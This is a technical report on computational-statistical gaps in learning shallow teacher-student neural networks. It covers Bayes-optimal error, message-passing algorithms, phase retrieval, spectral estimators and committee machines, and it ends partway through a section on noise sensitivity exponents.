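# Computational-statistical gaps in learning shallow neural networks

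## The teacher network, the posterior and the best possible error

A computational-statistical gap is a range of sample sizes in which the data determine an accurate answer but no known fast algorithm finds it. Such a gap seems to exist for neural networks with one hidden layer, when one network labels the data and a second network of the same shape is fitted to recover the first network's function. Monte Carlo sampling would give the best possible answer if it ran long enough, but in practice it can stall at a worse one. For some networks, a polynomial-time method does better than the stalled sampler.

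Physicists have long used this pairing of a "teacher" network and a "student" network as a model of learning. Camilli, Tieplova and colleagues (2025), in *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models*, trace its importance to a 1989 paper by Gardner and Derrida on the perceptron, a network with no hidden layer. The model is useful because a right answer exists, so one can compute how well the best possible learner would do and compare real algorithms with it. For decades this computation was feasible only for simplified networks, such as those with a few hidden neurons or fixed hidden weights. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, extended it to wide networks with almost any activation function. They found a "highly predictive solution" that practical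 algorithms may fail to reach.

### The teacher and the student

Each input x is a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and the teacher turns it into a single number:

f⁰(x) = vᵀσ(W⁰x/√d)/√k

The k × d matrix W⁰ holds the hidden weights, one row for each of the k hidden neurons. The activation function σ, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU) σ(z) = max(z, 0), acts on each neuron's input separately. The k readout weights v combine the neurons' outputs. Dividing by √d and √k keeps the neurons' inputs and the teacher's output of order one however large the network becomes. Each label y is the teacher's output plus Gaussian noise of variance Δ.

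The entries of W⁰ are drawn independently from a distribution with mean zero and variance one, called the prior. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) studies both Gaussian weights and weights that take only the values +1 and −1. The student receives a data set D of n labelled examples. It also has the activation function, the width k, the noise level Δ and the prior, so it lacks only W⁰.

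In a large, wide network, the best possible error is the same whether or not the student knows the readout weights v, because there are only k of them, compared with kd hidden weights W⁰. In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) split the information that the data carry about all the weights into the information about W⁰ when v is known and the information about v. The second part cannot exceed the entropy of v, which is of order k. When the number of samples is of order d² and the width k is of order d, this part is at most of order 1/d per sample and vanishes as d grows. The equivalence applies only to the final optimum, because the course of training does depend on whether the readouts are free to change.

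### The posterior and its average

Bayes' rule turns the prior and the data into a probability distribution over the student's weights, the posterior:

P(W | D) = P(W) · ∏ᵢ exp(−(yᵢ − f_W(xᵢ))²/2Δ) / Z(D)

Here f_W is the function that the network computes with hidden weights W, the product runs over the n examples, and Z(D) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A weight matrix has high posterior probability if it is plausible under the prior and its errors on the training labels are about the size of the noise.

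Suppose now that some learner, by whatever method, predicts the number c for a new input x. The teacher's weights came from the prior and the labels came from the teacher, so the posterior is exactly the distribution of the teacher given the data. Write ⟨f(x)⟩ for the average of f_W(x) over the posterior and V(x) for its variance. The expected squared error of the prediction is then

E[(f⁰(x) − c)² | D] = V(x) + (c − ⟨f(x)⟩)²

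V(x) does not depend on c, and the other term is zero when c = ⟨f(x)⟩ and positive otherwise. The best prediction is therefore the posterior average, and the Bayes-optimal error is V(x) averaged over inputs, data sets and teachers. (Every learner's error is larger by Δ when measured against noisy labels, but this report follows the usual convention and omits that constant.) The best predictor is generally not a network with k hidden neurons, because averaging s different networks of width k gives a network of width sk.

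The argument holds however c was produced, whether by a far wider network, a kernel method or an algorithm that nobody has invented yet. This is why *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala, 2023) can say that "no learning algorithm can reach better performance" from the same data. However, the bound applies to the error averaged over teachers, so an algorithm can beat it for a particular teacher. A program that ignores the data and always outputs the same matrix has zero error when the teacher happens to be that matrix, but does worse on all the others.

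The bound is tight because the student matches the teacher. A student with the wrong prior or noise level would compute a different average, and the squared term would be positive. Matching also rules out lack of knowledge about the problem as a reason for failure. If an efficient algorithm is given the exact architecture, prior and noise level and still misses the optimum, the obstacle is computational.

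How relevant such a bound is to ordinary machine learning is a separate question. Barbier and colleagues acknowledge in *Statistical physics of deep learning* that a teacher network may look artificial, but reply that neural networks can approximate very general classes of functions. This only partly answers the objection, because a network with random weights is a rather special case among the functions that networks can represent.

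### One posterior sample instead of the average

The posterior average is an integral over kd dimensions, and estimating it requires many weight matrices drawn from the posterior. Experimenters often have to use a single draw instead. The test error of a network with weights from a single draw is called the Gibbs error, and it has a fixed relation to the best possible error.

The relation rests on the Nishimori identity. The teacher and a fresh posterior sample are independent and have the same distribution given the data, so swapping them inside any average over teachers and data doesn't change its value. For a fixed input x, the teacher's output f⁰ and the sample's output f¹ are therefore independent draws with the same mean and the same variance V, and their expected squared difference is 2V. The Bayes-optimal error is V, so a single posterior sample has exactly twice that error.

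For the average of s independent samples, the teacher still contributes V, while the average contributes only V/s:

error of an average of s samples = V + V/s = (s + 1)/s × V

With s = 1 the factor is 2, and with s = 5 it is 1.2. Getting within one per cent of the optimum takes a hundred samples. The rule does not depend on neural networks. *A Regularized Conditional GAN for Posterior Sampling in Image Recovery Problems* (2022) proves it for reconstructed images, and *Geometric planted matchings in high dimensions* (2026) uses the factor of two to show that a hidden pairing between two sets of points is unrecoverable. Once a single posterior sample has almost nothing in common with the truth, the best estimator does no better than a constant guess.

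A second form of the identity is useful for computing errors. Let A be the mean square of the teacher's output and B the mean product of the teacher's output and a sample's output. By the swap, A is also the mean square of a sample's output, and B is also the mean product of two samples' outputs. Expanding the squares gives A − 2B + A = 2(A − B) for the Gibbs error and A − 2B + B = A − B for the Bayes-optimal error. Finding the Bayes-optimal error therefore reduces to finding B, which measures how much two networks drawn from the posterior agree on a new input. B depends on the overlaps between their weights, which are normalised inner products that are near zero when the data give no information about the individual neurons.

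Numerical experiments often rely on the factor of two. In *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier and colleagues estimate the optimal error by running a Monte Carlo sampler, taking one weight matrix per data set and halving its squared error. This is justified if the sampler has reached the posterior, but if it is stuck elsewhere, nothing guarantees that teacher and sample can be exchanged. In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, the same group argues, with numerical checks, that the relation still holds in the stuck states they encounter. They also halve the error of networks trained with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, but only to put all the curves on one scale. An algorithm that outputs a single network with twice the optimal error may be sampling the posterior perfectly, so that error alone does not establish a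 computational gap.

### Splitting the function by degree

What a student can learn from a given amount of data depends on the activation function, and the Hermite expansion shows how. The Hermite polynomials are 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on, one for each degree ℓ. For a standard Gaussian z they are uncorrelated with one another, which makes them the natural building blocks when the inputs are Gaussian. Any reasonable activation function is a weighted sum of them,

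σ(z) = Σ_ℓ (μ_ℓ/ℓ!) He_ℓ(z), with μ_ℓ = E[σ(z)He_ℓ(z)]

and because the pieces are uncorrelated, their contributions to the mean square simply add up: E[σ(z)²] = Σ_ℓ μ_ℓ²/ℓ!.

For ReLU the first coefficients are μ₀ = 1/√(2π), μ₁ = 1/2, μ₂ = 1/√(2π) and μ₃ = 0, and the mean square is 1/2. The constant term accounts for 1/(2π) ≈ 0.159 of that, which leaves a variance of about 0.341. The linear term supplies 0.250 of the variance and the quadratic term 0.080. Everything of higher degree together supplies only 0.011. The same arithmetic, from the coefficients that Barbier and colleagues list in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, gives a different picture for other activations. (ELU is a smoothed relative of ReLU.)

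| Activation | Linear part | Quadratic part | Higher degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.250 (73%) | 0.080 (23%) | 0.011 (3%) |
| ELU | 0.580 (94%) | 0.034 (6%) | 0.005 (1%) |
| tanh(2z) | 0.532 (84%) | 0 | 0.103 (16%) |

Like a single neuron, the whole teacher network splits into a linear function of x, a quadratic one and terms of higher degree. For readouts that average to zero, the variances of these parts are those in the table. If all readouts equal one, the variance of the quadratic part grows by a factor of 1 + γ, where γ = k/d is the width ratio. But the added part depends only on the length of x, and a student that knows the prior can predict it without any data.

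The parts differ greatly in how many numbers they involve. The linear part depends on the weights only through the vector vᵀW⁰, which has d entries. The quadratic part depends on the symmetric d × d matrix W⁰ᵀdiag(v)W⁰, where diag(v) is the matrix with the readouts on its diagonal. The cubic part depends on a three-way array. With d = 150, a size used repeatedly in the experiments, the linear part involves 150 numbers, the quadratic part 11,325 and the cubic part 573,800. All of them are computed from the same hidden weights, and with k = 75 there are only 11,250 weights. About twenty thousand samples are therefore far too few to estimate the cubic array entry by entry, but they may be enough to determine the weights that generate it.

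### Samples in proportion to d, and to d²

If the width k and the number of samples n both grow in proportion to d, the student can learn only the linear part of the teacher. Cui and colleagues calculated the Bayes-optimal error in this regime with the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials that is usually reliable but not rigorous. They found that the teacher is equivalent to a random linear function plus noise, where the noise replaces the non-linear part. For ReLU with its mean subtracted, the linear function has variance 0.25 and the noise has variance 0.091 + Δ.

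Ridge regression, which is linear least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, therefore attains the optimum if the penalty equals the ratio of noise to signal in the simpler problem (about 0.36 for ReLU when Δ = 0). Because ridge regression is fast, there is no computational-statistical gap in this regime. Cui and colleagues checked the formula against a Monte Carlo sampler for a ReLU teacher with d = k = 1000 and found good agreement. They also trained a network of width 1500 by gradient descent on a tanh teacher of width 700 with d = 500, and its error stayed above the bound, as expected.

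Camilli and colleagues later proved the equivalence for networks of any fixed depth. Their theorem requires an odd activation function with bounded first and second derivatives, so it covers tanh but not ReLU, for which the evidence is still the replica calculation and the simulation. The difference between the network and its linear stand-in vanishes as long as n grows more slowly than d^{3/2}, so the theorem also covers sample sizes that grow faster than d. The network must be wide, because with only a few hidden neurons the number of unknown weights is a small multiple of d, and a number of samples proportional to d can determine them.

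For a wide network the comparable scale is n proportional to d². The parameters are then the sample rate α = n/d² and the width ratio γ, and there are α/γ samples per hidden weight. For example, d = 150, k = 75 and α = 1 give 22,500 samples for 11,250 hidden weights, or two per weight. The linear part is easy to learn at this scale, because the samples outnumber its d unknowns by a factor that grows with d. Barbier and colleagues confirm in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* that their error curves for small α join those of Cui and colleagues for large n/d, at the point where the student has learned the linear part perfectly and nothing more.

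For ReLU with readouts that average to zero, the error starts at 0.091, and learning the quadratic part completely would reduce it to 0.011. Removing the last 0.011 requires knowledge of the individual rows of W⁰. Until the student has some of that knowledge, the higher-degree terms act as extra noise on the labels. Student neurons begin to align with particular teacher neurons only above a certain sample rate, called the specialisation transition. With tanh(2z), there is no quadratic part to learn, so reducing the error of 0.103 depends on that alignment.

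An early experiment suggested that ordinary training might manage all of this easily. Cui and colleagues took teachers with d = 30, 20 hidden neurons, Gaussian readouts and no label noise, and trained a student of width 30 with Adam. With on the order of d² samples, the test error fell to about 10⁻⁵. Kernel regression, which can learn at most the quadratic part at this scale, had errors about a thousand times larger, and ridge regression did even worse. The result is good evidence that the data suffice, but weak evidence about computing time, because an algorithm whose running time grows very quickly with d can still finish at d = 30. The choice of readouts also matters, because Barbier and colleagues later called their own evidence of hardness inconclusive for Gaussian readouts.

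### What counts as fast

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of its operations grows no faster than some fixed power of d. Reading the data takes of order d³ operations, since there are αd² inputs with d entries each. An exponential-time algorithm takes of order exp(cd) operations, for some constant c > 0. Doubling d from 100 to 200 multiplies d³ by 8 and exp(0.1d) by about 22,000. *Statistical physics of deep learning*, by Barbier and colleagues, argues that for many teachers the time a student needs before its neurons align grows exponentially with d. Because these definitions describe growth with d, testing such a claim requires repeating the experiment at several values of d and looking at the trend.

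Sampling means producing weight matrices whose distribution is the posterior, or close to it. Monte Carlo algorithms do this by making a long chain of small random changes to the weights, under rules that make the posterior the chain's long-run distribution. This guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite time and gives no useful bound on how long the chain must run. If one could sample in polynomial time, then by the (s + 1)/s rule a hundred posterior samples would give a predictor within one per cent of the best possible error. So in a hard phase, a range of sample sizes in which known efficient algorithms miss the optimum, nobody knows how to sample the posterior efficiently.

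The converse does not hold, because an algorithm can predict well without sampling. For example, GAMP-RIE is a polynomial-time estimator that alternates message passing with spectral denoising of a matrix. It learns the linear and quadratic parts and by construction never aligns individual neurons. For teachers with ±1 weights, Barbier and colleagues report in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* that it predicts better than a Monte Carlo sampler in the range where the sampler gets stuck. They leave open whether any polynomial-time learner can predict better than GAMP-RIE on the teachers that appear hard.

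## How learning can be possible but hard: the case of one neuron

A hard phase already appears when the teacher has a single neuron, and for this model much of the theory is rigorous. The label is y = g(z), where

z = w⁰·x/√d

and w⁰ is the teacher's vector of d weights. The function g may include noise. Inputs and weights are distributed as before, so z is a standard Gaussian number. The number of samples n now grows in proportion to d.

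The overlap m = |w·w⁰|/d measures how close a student w, sampled from the posterior, is to the teacher w⁰. It is 0 for unrelated vectors and 1 for identical ones. The absolute value is necessary because w⁰ and −w⁰ produce the same labels whenever g is even. An estimate achieves weak recovery, meaning it does better than chance, if its correlation with the teacher stays above some fixed positive number as d grows. It achieves full recovery if the correlation tends to one.

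The overlap also determines the Bayes-optimal error. When g is free of noise and has Hermite coefficients μ_ℓ,

error = Σ_ℓ (μ_ℓ²/ℓ!)(1 − m^ℓ)

All degrees of the function therefore improve together as m grows, unlike in a wide network.

### Three phases in one curve

Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, proved that for large d the overlap of a posterior sample settles on a single value, except possibly at isolated values of n/d. That value is the position of the highest maximum of the free entropy. For Gaussian weights their formula reduces to

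Φ(m) = (n/d) Ψ(m) + ½[m + ln(1 − m)]

Ψ(m) is the average log-probability of the label given a alone, when the neuron's input is z = √m·a + √(1 − m)·b and a and b are independent standard Gaussian numbers. It never decreases with m, because a better guess at z makes the label easier to predict. The other term falls as m grows, because fewer weight vectors lie that close to the teacher. More data give the Ψ term more weight.

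Suppose Φ has one maximum at a low overlap, possibly zero, and another at a high overlap. With few samples, Φ is larger at the low-overlap maximum. In this regime, called the impossible phase, a posterior sample has low overlap, and no learner can achieve a lower error than the one corresponding to that overlap.

As n/d increases, the informative maximum becomes higher than the uninformative one. Almost all of the posterior mass then moves to it, because a maximum that is lower by δ has about exp(δd) times less mass. For δ = 0.01 and d = 1000, that factor is about 22,000. In this hard phase, the data determine a good answer, but the uninformative maximum remains as a local maximum. With still more data, the local maximum disappears and the easy phase begins.

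A leftover maximum with almost no mass makes no difference to the posterior average, but the best known fast algorithm for this model stops there.

### Approximate message passing

Approximate message passing (AMP) keeps an estimate ŵ of the weights and a number V, the expected squared error per weight. One pass has four steps.

1. Estimate the neuron's input on each example: ωᵢ = xᵢ·ŵ/√d − V gᵢ, where gᵢ is the residual from the previous pass.
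2. Compute the new residual: gᵢ = (E[zᵢ | yᵢ] − ωᵢ)/V. The expectation treats zᵢ as Gaussian with mean ωᵢ and variance V before the label is taken into account.
3. Use the residuals to correct the weights: R = ŵ + (1/r) Σᵢ gᵢxᵢ/√d, where r is n/d times the mean of gᵢ².
4. Denoise: replace each ŵⱼ by the expected value of wⱼ given Rⱼ, treating Rⱼ as wⱼ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/r. For Gaussian weights this gives ŵ = R·r/(1 + r) and V = 1/(1 + r).

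For y = |z|, the label gives the size of z, and ω gives partial information about its sign. The expectation in the second step is then y·tanh(ωy/V).

The term −V gᵢ in the first step removes the effect that example i had on its own estimated input through the previous pass. In that pass, the example moved each weight ŵⱼ by about V xᵢⱼgᵢ/√d. When the algorithm multiplies ŵ by the same xᵢ again, these contributions add up to V gᵢ, since the squares xᵢⱼ² average to one. *Four lectures on Statistical Physics of Learning* (Loureiro, 2024) explains that subtracting this term keeps the estimated inputs and the true ones jointly Gaussian at every pass.

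This makes the algorithm's error predictable without running it. The vector R behaves like the teacher's weights plus fresh Gaussian noise, so only the noise level matters, and the noise level depends only on the overlap from the pass before:

r = 2(n/d) Ψ′(m), then m_new = r/(1 + r)

The slope of the free entropy is Φ′(m) = (n/d)Ψ′(m) − m/(2(1 − m)). Comparing this with the formula for m_new shows that m_new is larger than m exactly when the slope is positive, so each pass moves m in the direction that increases Φ. A pass also cannot jump over a maximum, because the update is an increasing function of m and maps the maximum to itself. An uninformed start has m close to zero, so AMP converges to the first maximum.

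The proofs behind the recursion assume a starting overlap that does not shrink as d grows, but random weights have an overlap of only about 1/√d with the teacher. Theorists usually model a random start with a small fixed overlap m, and Loureiro warns that this step is heuristic and hard to justify rigorously.

### The threshold for beating chance

If the label gives information about the sign of z, as with tanh or ReLU, then Φ slopes upwards at m = 0 and AMP beats chance for any positive n/d. If g is even, the slope at zero vanishes, and whether AMP beats chance depends on the curvature of Φ there.

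To find the curvature, compare the probability of a label when a is known with its probability when nothing is known. For small m the ratio is

1 + (m/2)(a² − 1) E[z² − 1 | y] + smaller terms

Averaging its logarithm gives Ψ(m) − Ψ(0) ≈ (m²/4) J, where

J = E_y[(E[z² − 1 | y])²]

J measures how much a label reveals about the size of z. The other part of the free entropy is about −m²/4 near zero, so

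Φ(m) − Φ(0) ≈ (m²/4)[(n/d) J − 1]

The point m = 0 is a local maximum when n/d is below 1/J and a local minimum when it is above. Each pass of the recursion multiplies a small overlap by (n/d)J, so the critical n/d for weak recovery by AMP is 1/J.

For y = |z|, the label determines z², so E[z² − 1 | y] = y² − 1. This has mean square 2, which gives a threshold of n/d = 1/2. No even activation has a lower threshold, because conditioning on y cannot increase the mean square of z² − 1.

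Learning from a coarser label takes more data. Suppose y is +1 when |z| exceeds 0.674 and −1 otherwise, so that both labels are equally common. The mean of z² − 1 given y is then +0.857 or −0.857, J is 0.735 and the threshold is 1.36. Noise also raises the threshold, at a rate that depends on the noise sensitivity exponent described in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026).

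### Phase retrieval in numbers

Learning from y = |z| is the real-valued version of phase retrieval. In optics and X-ray crystallography, detectors often record the strength of a wave but not its phase, and the task is to reconstruct the object without it. In the real-valued version, only the sign of z is missing.

With Gaussian weights and no noise, the data determine w⁰ up to its sign as soon as n/d exceeds 1. The free entropy shows why. Near m = 1, the label becomes predictable to within a width of about √(1 − m), so Ψ grows like −½ ln(1 − m) and

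Φ(m) ≈ ½(1 − n/d) ln(1 − m)

This falls to minus infinity for n/d < 1 and rises to plus infinity for n/d > 1. Barbier and colleagues suggest a slow algorithm that shows the same threshold. It tries all 2ⁿ combinations of signs and solves a linear system for each. With more equations than unknowns, only the true combination, or the one with every sign flipped, has a solution.

AMP needs more data than that. Setting m_new = m in the recursion and simplifying shows that the stationary overlaps between 0 and 1 satisfy

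n/d = m / (1 − √(1 − m)·S(m)), with S(m) = E[a²/cosh(√m·ab)]

where a and b are again independent standard Gaussian numbers. The right-hand side starts at 1/2 for m near 0, rises to 1.128 at m ≈ 0.85, and falls back to 1 as m approaches 1. This one curve contains all the thresholds:

- Below n/d = 1/2, the only maximum is at m = 0 and nobody beats chance.
- Between 1/2 and 1, there is one maximum at an intermediate overlap. AMP reaches it, and it is the best anyone can do.
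- Between 1 and 1.128, AMP reaches an intermediate maximum, but the highest one is at m = 1. A minimum separates the two.
- Above 1.128, the intermediate maximum is gone and AMP recovers the teacher.

The hard phase is the interval of n/d from 1 to 1.128. At n/d = 1.1, for example, the recursion stops at m ≈ 0.69, which corresponds to a test error of about 0.20, compared with 0.36 for guessing without data and zero for the Bayes-optimal estimator. AMP does much better than guessing here, so weak recovery can be easy even where full recovery is hard.

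Barbier and colleagues found the value 1.128 by evaluating their formulas numerically. A later paper, *Phase retrieval in high dimensions* (2020), extends the analysis to correlated inputs and complex numbers. It gives the information-theoretic threshold for full recovery as n/d = 1 in the real case and 2 in the complex case, and again finds a gap between the optimum and AMP.

The size of the gap depends on the labels and on the prior. Barbier and colleagues worked out several other cases, all without noise:

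| Label | Weights | AMP beats chance above | Data determine w⁰ above | AMP recovers w⁰ above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \|z\| | Gaussian | 0.5 | 1 | 1.128 |
| \|z\| | half zero, half Gaussian | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| sign of z | ±1 | 0 | 1.249 | 1.493 |
| sign of \|z\| − 0.674 | ±1 | 1.36 | 1 | 1.566 |
| max(z, 0) | 80% zero, 20% Gaussian | 0 | 0.4 | 0.589 |

The fourth row is the most extreme case, because between n/d = 1 and 1.36 the data determine every weight, yet AMP does no better than random guessing. Although the rule is simple to write down, a network with two hidden layers learned it only approximately in a test, and needed far more samples than AMP.

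The ReLU row shows another difference between information and computation. About half of the labels are zero and reveal only that z was negative. These labels do not lower the number of samples at which the data determine the weights, but AMP succeeds with clearly fewer samples when it uses them than when it discards them.

### Spectral estimators

A simpler way to beat chance is to compute one eigenvector. Mondelli and Montanari (2017), in *Fundamental Limits of Weak Recovery with Applications to Phase Retrieval*, study the matrix

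D = (1/n) Σᵢ T(yᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ

which is a covariance matrix of the inputs with a weight T(y) on each example. In expectation, its value along the teacher's direction exceeds its value along any other direction by E[T(y)(z² − 1)]. Because the sample is finite, the remaining eigenvalues spread out over a band. If the teacher's direction stands out from that band, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue correlates with w⁰.

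Mondelli and Montanari show that if T is scaled so that u = T/(1 − T) satisfies E[u(y)²] = d/n, the top eigenvector correlates with the teacher exactly when E[u(y)(z² − 1)] > d/n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the left-hand side is at most √(d/n)·√J, so the condition can hold only if n/d > 1/J. The best choice of T makes u proportional to E[z² − 1 | y], which attains the Cauchy–Schwarz bound and so satisfies the condition whenever n/d > 1/J.

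This is also AMP's threshold, because AMP acts much like the spectral method when its estimate is tiny. Its residual is then approximately E[z² − 1 | yᵢ]·ωᵢ, so apart from the correction term, each pass multiplies ŵ by a covariance matrix with the optimal u as its weights. Repeated multiplication by a matrix is the standard way to find its top eigenvector. Mondelli and Montanari prove that the linearised algorithm moves away from zero above 1/J, and that below 1/J the full algorithm falls back to zero even from a slightly informed start. *Construction of optimal spectral methods in phase retrieval* (2020) derives spectral estimators both from linearised message passing and from the curvature of a free entropy at the uninformative point.

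For y = |z| the optimal weight is

T(y) = (y² − 1)/(y² − 1 + √(2n/d))

which is negative for small labels. An input with a small label is nearly orthogonal to w⁰, so it counts as evidence against its own direction. Earlier methods used only non-negative weights and needed more data for this reason. On a photograph measured through simulated diffraction patterns, the new weights gave a good estimate at n/d = 4, where an older scheme that discards the largest labels needed 12.

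Mondelli and Montanari also prove that no estimator beats chance in noise-free phase retrieval when n/d is below 1/2, so weak recovery has no hard phase in that model. They construct another model where weak recovery does have a hard phase. Its labels take values in two separate ranges, with probabilities chosen so that E[z² − 1 | y] is zero for every y. J is then zero and the spectral threshold is infinite, although a finite n/d suffices in principle.

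### Worst cases, overfitting and slow convergence

The gap differs from NP-hardness, which concerns worst-case data sets. Here the data are random, and an NP-hardness proof does not show whether such typical cases are hard. In phase retrieval, 13 per cent more samples turn an apparently hard problem into an easy one. Barbier and colleagues call it a "formidable open question" whether some efficient algorithm beats AMP in the hard phase. They conjectured that none does, but Loureiro points out an exception for noise-free phase retrieval, where a method based on lattice reduction succeeds from n/d = 1.

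In the hard phase, AMP does not fit the training labels. This differs from overfitting, in which a student fits the training labels too closely and predicts new ones badly. For y = |z|, AMP's final estimate assigns example i the value yᵢ·tanh(|ωᵢ|yᵢ/V), which is always smaller than yᵢ, while the teacher's weights fit every label exactly. The training data are therefore enough to show that the teacher's weights are a better solution, but AMP does not find them.

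Giving AMP more time does not solve the problem either. Each pass takes on the order of nd operations, and Troiani, Dandi and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental computational limits of weak learnability in high-dimensional multi-index models*, expect AMP to need about log d passes from a random start above the weak-recovery threshold, which their simulations support. In phase retrieval, the squared correlation with the teacher starts near 1/d and at first grows by a factor of 2n/d per pass. With d = 1000 and n/d = 1, it doubles with each pass, so about ten passes are enough. At n/d = 0.51 the factor is only 1.02, and the same growth takes about 350 passes. At 0.49 the correlation shrinks instead. At n/d = 1.1, AMP reaches an overlap of 0.69, and further passes do not improve it.

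## Networks with a few hidden neurons

A student network can learn the average of a teacher's hidden neurons without learning any individual neuron. Suppose the width k is fixed while n and d grow in proportion. All readout weights equal one, so the only unknowns are the kd hidden weights. The overlap between a posterior sample W and the teacher is now a k × k matrix q with entries qⱼₗ = wⱼ·w⁰ₗ/d.

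Renumbering the k hidden neurons does not change the labels, so every set of weights that fits the data has k! equally probable orderings under the posterior. Averaging over all of them gives a weight matrix with identical rows, regardless of the data. Theorists remove this ambiguity by giving the student a vanishingly small amount of information about the teacher, which singles out one ordering.

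With few samples, the rows of the posterior average stay identical even after the hint, so every student neuron aligns with the same average direction. With more samples, the rows differ, and each student neuron aligns with its own teacher neuron. This change is the specialisation transition. If all teacher neurons are equally easy to learn, q_a and q_s determine the whole overlap matrix, whose off-diagonal entries are q_a/k and whose diagonal entries are q_s + q_a/k. Specialisation means that q_s is positive. The sum q_a + q_s measures how well the student recovers the average direction, and equals one when recovery is exact.

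Specialisation requires a non-linear activation. If σ is linear, the label depends only on the sum of the teacher's rows, so no amount of data can identify the individual rows.

### The committee machine

The standard example is the committee machine, in which each hidden neuron casts a vote of +1 or −1 and the label is the majority:

y = sign(Σₗ sign(w⁰ₗ·x))

In the early 1990s, Schwarze, Hertz and other physicists used the replica method to predict the specialisation transition in this model and to calculate the best possible error. They did not prove these predictions, and they had no efficient algorithm to compare with the optimum.

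Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018), in *The committee machine*, supplied a proof under one assumption, and an algorithm. For Gaussian weights, their free entropy is

Φ(q) = (n/d) Ψ(q) + ½[Tr q + ln det(I − q)]

This is the single-neuron formula with the overlap matrix in place of m. In Ψ(q), the inputs of the k neurons are z = √q·a + √(I − q)·b, where a and b are independent standard Gaussian vectors of length k.

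The proof builds a continuous path from the full network to two small problems. One is to estimate the k weights attached to a single input coordinate from noisy observations of them. The other is to estimate the inputs of the k neurons from one label. Aubin and colleagues calculate how the free entropy changes along the path and show that the end points match the formula. One step assumes that a certain sum of derivatives never becomes negative, which they could not prove.

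Their AMP algorithm follows the same four steps as the version for one neuron, with vectors and matrices in place of numbers. It keeps k estimated weights and a k × k matrix of uncertainties for every input coordinate. Its performance again follows a recursion, this time for the overlap matrix:

R = 2(n/d) ∇Ψ(q), then q_new = R(I + R)⁻¹

The algorithm is slow for more than two neurons because the expected inputs of the neurons, given a label, are integrals over k dimensions. The results below for large k come from analysing the recursion.

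### Two neurons

With k = 2, the label is +1 or −1 if the neurons agree and 0 if they disagree. Aubin and colleagues ran AMP from random starts on ten data sets with d = 10,000, and the averaged results matched the recursion very closely.

For Gaussian weights, specialisation begins at n/d ≈ 2.04. Below that value, the student does best by using one direction for both neurons. Above it, q_s grows continuously from zero and the error falls quickly. AMP is optimal on both sides, so specialisation has no hard phase here.

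When the weights are ±1, the data determine the teacher completely once n/d exceeds 1.54. This is close to a lower bound of 1.33 on n/d, which follows from counting bits. The three labels have probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so each carries at most 1.5 bits, and there are 2d unknown signs to determine. AMP begins to specialise at n/d ≈ 1.58 but finds the teacher only from 1.99. The range from 1.54 to 1.99 is therefore a hard phase, and AMP has already specialised in most of it, so a student can tell the neurons apart and still be stuck at a suboptimal solution.

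### A gap that grows with the width

For large k, the relevant number of samples is of order kd, a fixed number per hidden weight. The calculation takes d to infinity before k, so k is a vanishing fraction of d. It also assumes that the overlap matrix has the symmetric form with q_a and q_s.

The votes of many neurons add up to a nearly Gaussian number. Whether two networks give the same label then depends only on the correlation between their vote totals, which for the teacher and a posterior sample is

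ρ = (2/π)(q_a + arcsin q_s)

The sample gives the wrong label with probability arccos(ρ)/π. Aubin and colleagues measure the optimal error as half the mean squared difference between the label and its posterior average, which equals the same value.

A student that has learned the average direction exactly but has not specialised has q_a = 1 and q_s = 0. Its correlation with the teacher is 2/π, and its error is 0.28. More samples do not lower this error until the student specialises.

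The specialised solution first appears as a local maximum of the free entropy at 7.17 samples per weight. It becomes the highest maximum at 7.65, where the optimal error drops abruptly. When there are many samples per weight, the optimal error is approximately 1.25 divided by the number of samples per weight, so it is about 0.025 at 50 samples per weight.

AMP stays at 0.28 because of how ρ depends on q_s. For small q_s, arcsin q_s = q_s + q_s³/6 + …, and the first term raises the correlation exactly as q_a does, so a little specialisation gives no advantage over better knowledge of the average direction. The advantage comes only from the cubic term, which makes each pass of the recursion turn a small q_s into a value proportional to q_s², so a q_s that starts near zero shrinks.

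This remains true as long as n/d is much smaller than k². Once n/d is comparable to k², terms neglected in the large-k calculation could begin to matter, and Aubin and colleagues did not work out whether they would let AMP escape. Either way, the number of samples per weight that AMP needs grows at least in proportion to k, while the optimal learner needs 7.65. The gap for a single neuron in phase retrieval was only 13 per cent.

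They take the gap as strong evidence that no efficient algorithm learns such a network in this range. They also conjecture that a student with more neurons than the teacher would do no better than AMP.

### One neuron under heavy noise

The committee machine leaves open which activations cause a large gap. Defilippis and colleagues answer much of this question with a single number, the noise sensitivity exponent β⋆. They first study a single neuron with very noisy labels,

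y = √λ·σ(z) + ξ

where ξ is standard Gaussian noise and σ is an even function, scaled here to have mean zero and variance one. The signal-to-noise ratio λ is small.

For each whole number β ≥ 1, let

ν_β = E[σ(z)^β (z² − 1)]

The exponent β⋆ is the smallest β for which ν_β is nonzero. If σ has a quadratic part, then ν₁ = μ₂ is nonzero and β⋆ = 1. This is true of |z|, and of ReLU, ELU and most other activations without a symmetry. The degree-4 Hermite polynomial has no quadratic part, but its square correlates with z² − 1, so β⋆ = 2. Tanh has no quadratic part either, and it also has β⋆ = 2 because tanh² and z² both increase with |z|.

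Larger values of β⋆ require finely tuned functions. A numerical check showed that β⋆ is at most 2 for every even polynomial of degree below 20. At degree 20, one can combine Hermite polynomials so that ν₁ and ν₂ both vanish, and Defilippis and colleagues use this to construct functions with β⋆ equal to 3 and 4. The older information and generative exponents describe how the required number of samples grows with d, and they do not distinguish these cases.

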